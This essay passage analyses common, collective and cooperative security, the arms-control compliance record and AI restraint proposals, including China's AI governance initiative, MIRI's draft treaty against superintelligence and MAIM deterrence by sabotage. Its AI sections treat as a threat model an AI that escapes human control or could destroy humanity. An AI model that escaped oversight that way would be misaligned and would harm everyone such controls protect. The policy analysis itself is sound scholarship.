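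| Version of the game | Value of racing alone | Value of restraining alone | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | Never pays |
| Common security | 3, because the 5 was an illusion | 0 | 2/3 |
| Collective security | 3, after a penalty of 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Cooperative security | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Openness alone | 5 | 1 | Never pays |

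The last row shows why cooperative security needs compatible aims. If racing alone is worth 5 to a state, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint 1 + 3*p*, so the state races however well it can monitor its rival. Early warning also makes racing alone less valuable, because the other side starts to catch up sooner. But with these numbers, that value has to fall below 4, the value of mutual restraint, before the state can tolerate even slight doubt about its rival and still choose restraint.

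In every version, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because its payoff is 2 instead of 0 or 1. Common, collective and cooperative security can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but two states that are already racing still each need a reason to expect the other to stop. The game also leaves out change over time, including the chance that a state falls behind while it waits for proof of its rival's restraint.

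### Who has meant what by the names

The UN's French text of *Common Security: A Blueprint for Survival*, the Palme report by the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, misleadingly translates "common security" as *sécurité collective*. Its title is *Sécurité collective: un plan de survie*, and its six principles appear under the heading "Principes de la sécurité collective". According to the French text, a worldwide policy of *sécurité collective* depends first of all on an understanding between Washington and Moscow. That would be an odd place to start in a system like the League's, but it makes sense for two rivals who can destroy each other.

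Although the UN has sometimes conflated collective security and common security, *Concepts of Security*, a 1985 study written for it by a group of experts, treated them as separate concepts.

"Cooperative security" has caused more confusion, because people who deliberately used the phrase disagreed about what it meant. According to *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, several scholars and officials have claimed to have coined it. A 1988 symposium on the Pacific used it as little more than a synonym for "security cooperation". Tsumori found it in a NATO document from the Brussels summit of May 1989, where it covered both opposing blocs. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, used it at the UN in September 1990. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, spoke of cooperative security structures around the time of German unification that October.

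Tsumori's article is about a single dispute, whether cooperative security includes collective security. The 1994 Brookings volume argues that it does. It compares cooperative security to preventive medicine and collective security to treating symptoms, and holds that a complete cooperative system would include collective security as a last guarantee to any member under attack. Abram and Antonia Chayes list five elements of such a system: strong norms, open and nondiscriminatory membership, transparency, active management of the rules, and sanctions.

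The Canadian scholar David Dewitt described something looser in 1994, in a paper on common, comprehensive and cooperative security in the Asia-Pacific. He wanted open membership and did not want a dominant power to write the rules. He thought that security faced threats other than war and that bodies other than governments mattered. He treated new institutions as optional and emphasized a habit of dialogue, including meetings at which officials and academics spoke in a personal capacity. Tsumori concluded that this version had no place for collective punishment.

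Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, agreed with the Canadians on nearly everything else, but his cooperative security included both common and collective security, along with parts of a broader idea called comprehensive security. Cohen quotes him summarizing it as a preference for consultation, reassurance, transparency, prevention and interdependence over their opposites. That describes a style of diplomacy more than a security arrangement, since two governments could consult, reassure each other and disclose information without agreeing to limit anything or saying what they would do if one of them attacked.

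The dispute had practical consequences in countries debating whether to send soldiers abroad. Joachim Krause, a German policy scholar, complained that many Germans treated cooperative security as security without force, when it required a country to be able and willing to join military action. In Japan, the diplomat Takahiro Shinyo proposed the concept as a basis for letting Japanese troops do more on peacekeeping missions, including escort duty and using weapons against people obstructing the mission. In 1996, a Social Democratic Party committee used the same concept for a policy that rejected repelling aggression by force, and wanted to build that policy on Japan's military alliance with the United States.

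Tsumori wanted to keep collective security out of the definition. He argued that preventing a conflict is different from ending one, because nobody has been hurt before the fighting starts and prevention usually takes far less time and effort. Deterrence can also set off the arms races that reassurance is meant to avoid. If prevention failed, governments could turn to collective security or self-defence under those names, and he saw no need for a term that covered everything. He admitted that the line was hard to draw in Europe, where NATO was doing both jobs.

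The Brookings definition is more complete as a policy, because a government deciding whether to disarm will ask who would help if it were attacked. Tsumori's is more useful for telling arrangements apart, because if cooperative security includes collective security, the term covers both a plan that relies on inspections and consent and a plan that relies on bombing violators.

Cohen thought "cooperative security" had become a vague slogan and wanted to base it on institutions that already worked. His model has four concentric rings. Individual security, meaning human rights, is at the centre. Around it are collective security among the members, collective defence against outsiders, and an outer ring in which members promote stability beyond their borders by diplomatic, economic and, if necessary, military means. He thought only NATO operated effectively in all four, and he warned that larger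 powers might use the outer ring to justify unwarranted intervention in smaller states.

The answers to the five questions are very different for Cohen's cooperative security than for Steinbruner's. In Cohen's version, the members are liberal democracies, some of the danger comes from outsiders, and the response may be an air campaign, such as the one NATO conducted over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. Steinbruner wanted rules that everybody would accept, including Russia, which objected strongly to the Kosovo campaign.

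NATO still uses the phrase "cooperative security". In 2010 its members named collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security as the alliance's three core tasks. By cooperative security they meant partnerships with other countries, work on arms control, and openness to new European members. Arms control is part of Steinbruner's program and reassures a rival, but admitting new members extends collective defence, and Russia treated it as a threat.

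### China's four adjectives

China has made the most persistent use of the vocabulary. In May 2014, at a summit in Shanghai of a regional forum called the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia, President Xi Jinping called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Dewitt had put three of the four adjectives in his title twenty years earlier. In the speech, Xi (2014), in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, defined each of them:

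- Common security means respecting and ensuring the security of every country, and no country should seek absolute security at others' expense.
- Comprehensive security covers terrorism, crime, energy, disasters and other dangers as well as war.
- Cooperative security means promoting the safety of each country and of the region through dialogue, starting with subjects that are not too sensitive.
- Sustainable security rests on economic development, which Xi described as the foundation of security.

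Parts of Xi's proposal are close to Palme's. Xi said that every country has an equal right to take part in the region's security, whatever its social system, and that Asian countries "will swim or sink together". But he based this on how close their interests are, whereas Palme based it on the ability of two enemies to destroy each other. Xi did not propose parity or name any weapon that China or its neighbours should give up. He asked for more frequent meetings of foreign ministers, a way for defence ministries to consult, and a task force to supervise confidence-building measures. The task force comes closest to the 1990s program.

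Xi also said that it was for the people of Asia to run Asia's affairs, and that strengthening a military alliance aimed at a third party did not help common security. The United States has alliances with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, so Xi was criticising American policy as well as presenting a theory of security. A government could make the same objection to alliances for the reason Palme gave, that they frighten the other side, or because it would be stronger if its neighbours had no allies.

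The formula then became part of a larger doctrine, the Global Security Initiative, which Xi announced in April 2022. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *When the process matters more than the content* reports that foreign diplomats had to guess at its meaning and that Chinese officials, who were required to mention it, had only a vague idea of its content. In February 2023, Foreign Minister Qin Gang released a concept paper and asked in his speech how countries could achieve common security (China's Foreign Ministry, 2023). The Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative* points out that the paper opens with Xi's six commitments, the first of which is the four-adjective concept.

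Three days after the paper appeared, the ministry published a twelve-point proposal on the war in Ukraine, calling for a ceasefire and peace talks. The proposal did not name Russia as the aggressor, although the organisations that marked the Palme report's fortieth anniversary had held the Russian government responsible for the invasion.

In October 2023 China applied the formula to AI. In the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), it asked all countries to commit to the four-part vision and to put equal emphasis on development and security. China's mission to the United Nations then circulated the document there.

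The five questions can be applied to the text. The dangers it names are misuse by terrorists and criminals, interference in other countries through AI, and states that obstruct others with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It calls for every country to take part, with equal rights to develop and use AI. In ordinary times, governments would exchange information, test systems according to their level of risk, and build AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The text sets no penalty for states that fail to do this. On aims, it assumes that countries share an interest in AI that benefits humanity.

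These answers are closest to cooperative security because they rest on consent and some openness, but they lack the agreed limits central to the 1990s program. China's text would not require any state to build less than it wants, and the testing and monitoring it recommends would follow each country's own rules. It supports a UN institution to govern AI, which could one day be assigned to check limits. As it stands, the text is closer to what the Pacific symposium meant by the term in 1988, which was security cooperation in general.

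Chinese statements in 2026 kept most of the positions and often left out the formula. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported from Shanghai in July that Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns. In the fuller version of the report, The Yeshiva World's *China's Xi Calls For More Global Efforts To Guide AI*, he also opposed placing one's own security above that of other countries. Palme could have written the same about missiles, but Xi was talking about AI, while American export controls kept the most advanced chips from China. Americans who support those controls believe they would be less secure if China got the chips, so each government can accuse the other of seeking safety at its expense.

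Before the Shanghai conference, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw the organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. Liu Bin, speaking for China's Foreign Ministry that month, named openness, controllability, mutual learning among civilisations, and solidarity as four principles for governing AI.

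On 15 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports the reply of the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that safeguards should be strengthened promptly to stop AI getting out of control and that no country or company could find the solution alone. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. He did not say whether China would slow down if others did, which a government considering restraint would most want to know.

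Eight days later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and called for cross-border cooperation in emergencies. He also asked governments to act prudently with military AI, so as to avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race, and to leave the final decision to humans. Xinhua's accounts of Guo's and Fu's remarks do not include the four-part formula. Yet Fu's warning about misjudgement and arms races is closer to Palme's reasoning than most of what China had said while using the words "common security".

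Proposals for AI restraint have to be sorted by their answers to the five questions, not by whether they use the phrase "common security". The most important answers are what would happen to a state that broke the limit and why the others expect it to comply. A proposal that calls itself common security but cuts off chips to any country that exceeds a cap relies on collective security, provided that the rule also applies to its sponsors. If the rule applies only to their rival, the proposal is closer to deterrence, or to an attempt to stay ahead. A proposal that merely asks two governments to stop because neither could control what it was building relies on common security, even if it never mentions security.

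## Whether limits hold without punishment

When a state breaks a limit, the others ask it for an explanation under cooperative security and punish it under collective security. Which response is better depends on why states keep limits and on whether rivals will let inspectors see enough to discover a breach. Scholars have debated both questions for more than thirty years, mostly from the record of arms control.

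### The case for relying on consent

Chayes and Chayes, lawyers who wrote on compliance for the 1990s program of cooperative security, made the best-known argument for consent in *On Compliance* (1993). They admit that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties, because nobody knows how to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The claim that states generally comply is therefore an assumption, and so is the realist claim that they comply only when it suits them.

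The Chayeses find their own assumption more plausible partly because governments are busy. Officials follow an existing rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others. The rule usually suits the state anyway, because a treaty binds only states that accept it, and their agencies may have spent years shaping the text. Governments also word treaties very carefully, which would be a waste of time if they did not feel bound by them.

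The Chayeses think states usually fall short of their treaty obligations because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or the change takes time, rather than because they decided to cheat. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. American communities tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the Chayeses think treaties can survive a similar level of minor violations.

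The Chayeses' main example from arms control is a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles and required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the border, pointing across Siberia, and said it tracked objects in space. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Chayeses call this process jawboning, in which the other parties rebut a government's excuses one by one until it has to comply or openly defy them.

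But besides arguing, Washington withheld something Moscow wanted by making progress on new agreements depend on the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, also sees a less flattering reason for such patience. It thinks that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

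### Easy treaties and hard ones

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that compliance is generally high, but disagree that enforcement hardly matters. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75 per cent and make no more mistakes than a rival district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. Compliance may similarly be high because states choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect the others to break.

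Downs and colleagues equate a treaty's difficulty with its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. To deter cheating, the injured country suspends the treaty for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to be longer. Even a permanent end to cooperation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

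Many arms agreements look shallow by this measure. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze land-based missile launchers at the number each superpower already had or was building. SALT II would have let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members, and they broke it more often. They could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Neither ambiguous terms nor a lack of money explains these violations.

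Downs and colleagues concede that three deep agreements, the INF and CFE treaties and START, had little provision for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system that would have kept arming no longer existed, so the treaties may have required less than they seem to. That is plausible for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less plausible for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

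Both camps also claim the success of a 1978 rule on oil tankers. For more than twenty years, governments had tried to limit how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limits. The 1978 rule instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied. The Chayeses credit how easy the rule was to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Officials who could see a violation could also punish it on the spot, so the case can't show whether easy checking or the threat of detention mattered more.

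Enforcement in the tariff example is also mild, because the injured country only stops keeping its side of the bargain. Two rivals can therefore enforce a limit without a penalty clause or a coalition, if each can resume what it gave up. Common security can work this way, but it offers much less protection if the cheat has gained a lead that the other cannot make up, or if the injured state does not want the forbidden weapon back.

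### How much inspection rivals can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why arms control is rare, because a state could prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked. But inspections can be dangerous, since an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

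In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to monitor it. In each period the monitoring state either attacks or offers the other a share of whatever they are disputing. The attack also stands for sanctions or an arms race. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to start a secret program, which costs money and may fail. A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and fighting, and a state caught cheating loses its share of the savings.

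If one leaves out the model's allowance for delay, some level of reward can keep the arming state honest when

(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × *B* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. *B* is the largest benefit the deal can offer, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were punished, and *c* is the program's cost. The left side is the expected loss to a state that cheats, since the other side learns of the program if it succeeds and may detect it if it doesn't, and the right side is the state's expected gain.

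For illustration, suppose that *B* is 10, *G* is 30 and *c* is 1. If a program has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, a 37.5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a more skilled state has a 30 per cent chance of success, deterrence requires about a 71 per cent chance of detection.

Call this minimum *d*₁. If satellites and spies can reach it by themselves, the deal needs no inspectors. If they can't, the arming state has to open up, and every step makes it easier to attack. Beyond some level, *d*₂, the watching state would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the bargain. When inspectors are necessary, a deal is possible if and only if

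*d*₁ ≤ *d*₂

If *d*₂ is 60 per cent in the example, only the less skilled of the two states can reach a deal. If inspection revealed nothing useful for an attack, there would be no *d*₂, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

Coe and Vaynman test this on negotiations between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could limit them without inspectors. It was harder to tell an aircraft industry from a bomber industry. France insisted on inspection because it feared Germany. Britain refused because, as the Admiralty warned, inspectors might discover that some of its stocks were dangerously low, and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The conferences produced no limits on armies or air forces. In the INF talks, American officials abandoned their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time once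 they considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories.

The naval treaties are a success in this account, though Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Both claims can be true, because spies could count battleships more easily than they could determine how much the ships weighed.

### The Soviet germ program

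The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not want them back, so it could not credibly threaten to retaliate in kind.

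The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this credible. Western governments learned how large the program was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

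Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Gorbachev, and American and British experts visited four sites in 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these soon stopped, and its military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

None of the Chayeses' usual excuses for noncompliance applies. The ban was clear, and the Soviet government had only to refrain from something. The case fits the argument of Downs and colleagues much better, since violations were unlikely to be detected and the treaty set no penalty for them. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in December 1991. He was a defector with a book to sell, and he can't speak for the Politburo. If others shared his belief,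 earlier inspections might have removed one motive for the program.

Governments spent years in the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought *d*₁ was higher than *d*₂.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq expanded its nuclear work in the 1980s after a punishment. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger program to enrich uranium, which it hid from regular inspectors.

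After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles under inspection, with an embargo on its oil to remain until it did. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq hid most of its biological program until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel and the government then disclosed much more.

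By then there was little left to find, because Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and suspended its programs by 1996, though it meant to resume them once the sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, explain that Iraq still obstructed inspectors because Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and to question the security office that both hid the weapons programs and protected him. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he still had weapons.

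The embargo, the inspections and the threat of bombing disarmed Iraq when its promises under the NPT had not. But a state has little reason to comply if the penalty will continue either way. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if this had not endangered the regime, and that there would then have been no war. The last months before the invasion make this doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces and found no revived nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, arguing that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. Inspectors can't protect a state whose opponent has already decided to remove its government.

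### North Korea and Syria

The Chayeses' 1993 article mentions North Korea as a country that had accepted inspection under pressure. By the time the article appeared, inspectors had caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium, and it had announced that it would leave the NPT. The treaty lets members leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea suspended its notice in June 1993, a day before it took effect. In late 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, it expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to wait only one more day to leave the treaty.

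The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested a missile and then a bomb. The Council later banned most of the country's exports, but North Korea had tested six bombs by 2017. Other governments had strong reasons to hold back. China, North Korea's main trading partner, feared the country's collapse, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

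Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state caught cheating faces a response bad enough to deter it, but North Korea never faced one. In the 1970s, American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon plants that could have produced plutonium. Both relied on American protection that they could not replace, so Washington could threaten to withhold it. North Korea did not depend on Washington in this way.

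Syria promised to give up its chemical weapons under a direct threat. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. While the United States prepared to strike, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its stockpile instead. Syria, which had never agreed to do so without a threat, then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had removed the last of them by June 2014, during a civil war.

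But Syria had not declared everything. From 2014, its forces dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical, on several towns. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, found the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate.

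The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France struck again. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Downs and colleagues hold that a penalty must hurt a violator at least as much as cheating helps it. The Syrian government was fighting for its survival, and damage to an airbase probably did not meet that standard.

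### What failures leave out

These four cases are well known because the limits failed, so they can't show how often limits hold. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and admitted inspectors in the early 1990s without being threatened with attack. But the war on its borders had ended and its white government expected to lose power, so it may have lost little by giving up the bombs.

Broader surveys avoid some of this bias. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, counts 37 agreements on conventional arms since 1919, of which 29 came in periods when governments were optimistic about peace. Those periods cover about 32 years and the pessimistic ones about 70, so governments signed roughly nine agreements a decade when optimistic and one when pessimistic. The victors of the world wars imposed some of the 29 on the losers. Ten agreements on his list remain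 in force, mostly covering islands, straits or the aftermath of local conflicts, and none limits the forces of two rival great powers.

Lippert expects a stronger state to give up part of its advantage only if it cannot afford to keep racing and either fears that the current balance is dangerous or expects more peaceful times. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, arms control is also possible when relations are tense, and Lippert's eight examples of agreements from bad times give this some support. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can also lead to agreements. In such periods, states that had relied on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements, and states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspection. The INF Treaty, which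 followed Gorbachev's rise, looks like an example of the latter.

New START, a recent nuclear treaty, was another test of limits without inspectors. Signed in 2010, it limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine. Russia said it would still observe the limits, and the United States reported no large breach before the treaty ended in February 2026. The Chayeses could call this compliance by consent. Downs and colleagues could reply that neither country much wanted to exceed the limits, and that satellites would have revealed a large build-up.

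Limits are harder to design for technology that civilians also use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors have to see more of what a government wants to hide. This applies to both germ laboratories and AI data centres.

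The record also omits undiscovered breaches. A defector revealed the extent of the Soviet program, and a family quarrel forced much of Iraq's confession. A program with no defector, accident or victims would be missing from the record, so the known cases probably make cheating look easier to detect than it is. The record also omits governments that considered cheating but decided the punishment would be too severe.

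## AI proposals that rely on force or pressure

Some plans for restraining AI draw the more pessimistic lesson from the arms control record and would have states stop a violator by force or sabotage, or by cutting off its chips. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with a commentary. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, and that many of its numbers are guesses.

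### A treaty against superintelligence

The treaty would protect its members from superintelligence built by anyone, including a member. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will have that ability, so the draft limits the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

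| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Companies already exceed these limits. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Members would also have to ban research that makes training much more efficient, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year.

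The proposed treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty can exempt smaller owners.

The treaty is open to every state, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the initial members of its Executive Council and would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical staff. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally be refused both the chips and the machines that make them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or let the others disable them. North Korea, by contrast, kept its reactor when it left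 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a smaller state broke the limits, the Council could make it give up hardware. The Council could also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member could take such action on its own if it had credible evidence that a state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It could not annex territory or use the action to change a government, and it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

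### How far the treaty is collective security

Like collective security, the draft applies one rule to everyone and names no enemy in advance. It also avoids disputes over who the aggressor is, because any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the state says it was doing.

It may also lessen an old weakness of collective security, that states will not fight for a distant victim. If superintelligence would kill everyone, every member is a potential victim and has its own reason to act. But this only motivates governments that believe in the danger. The rest are tempted, as usual, to leave the work to others, and the draft lets them, because it permits Protective Actions but does not require them. Members must only assist reasonable measures or at least not impede them, which is less than collective security requires.

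The treaty is weakest if the violator is the United States or China. Because the Council needs consensus, the violator could block sanctions, any recommendation of force, and even a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The other power would still have its spies, and its inspectors at declared data centres. If they discovered a secret project, it could complain, leave the treaty or attack a nuclear-armed state. The two founders would therefore mainly deter each other, while supervising everyone else much as the great powers did in the Concert of Europe. The authors accept this because neither power would join on other terms, which is also why the great powers have a veto in the UN Security Council.

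The legal basis is also shaky. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if an armed attack occurs, but a training run is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the strike. Members can agree not to object to one another's strikes, but a non-member whose data centre was bombed would not have agreed to that.

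MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. Such alliances exist to defeat an enemy rather than to deter one, as NATO does. The essay argues that some companies and governments want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so the others must make it impossible to build.

The comparison with Britain's wartime alliance with Stalin is a good answer to people who say that Washington and Beijing could never cooperate, but that alliance came late. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939, took part in dividing Poland, and became Britain's ally only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A treaty against superintelligence would have to come before the disaster that makes the danger obvious. MIRI concedes that the threat may not yet be clear, but expects it to become clearer in time.

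### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states are already restraining each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive whose doubts about controlling superintelligence appeared earlier. In their view, a state that rushes could lose control of its AI and endanger all the others, or keep control and perhaps dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks that degrade a training run or, at worst, missile strikes on a data centre.

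*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. It also recommends keeping chips and trained models away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen armies and economies. States could go on competing as long as none made a bid for dominance.

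These proposals match deterrence on all five questions. Each state wants protection from a rival's AI project, and no state has to join anything. In ordinary times a state spies on its rivals and prepares to sabotage them, and after a violation it carries out the sabotage. The states' aims can be completely opposed.

MAIM and common security both start from rivals who can hurt each other, but they give governments different reasons for restraint. If sabotage stopped working, a government that relied on common security would still hold back because it believed that racing endangered its own people too, whereas under MAIM a government that was sure it could control its AI would have no reason to. MAIM is not collective security either, since no state promises to help another and the saboteur may itself be the state closest to dominance. The openness of data centres resembles cooperative security,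 but under MAIM it mainly helps rivals judge when to strike, and the system has no agreed limits.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to a state, that an attempt to gain it costs 10, and that rivals wreck the project with probability *s*. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *s*) × 100 is more than 10, so sabotage has to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If rivals also inflict a loss of 40 whenever they succeed, about 64 per cent is enough. But inflicting a loss of that size probably means attacking something besides the data centre, which brings the two sides closer to war.

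### What critics say about MAIM

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly favorable to deterrence, because a state that fears sabotage will slow down, whereas a state in a race speeds up. But the paper doubts that deterrence could permanently halt AI, and warns of possible military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. A state can therefore make war more likely by improving its computer security.

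Critics also question whether governments would know when to act. The essay *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that governments will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. A government that fears missing the moment has reason to strike early, so its rival has reason to hide its progress. The essay recommends a shared AI programme under international oversight. Mazarr's paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also seeks an alternative to threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

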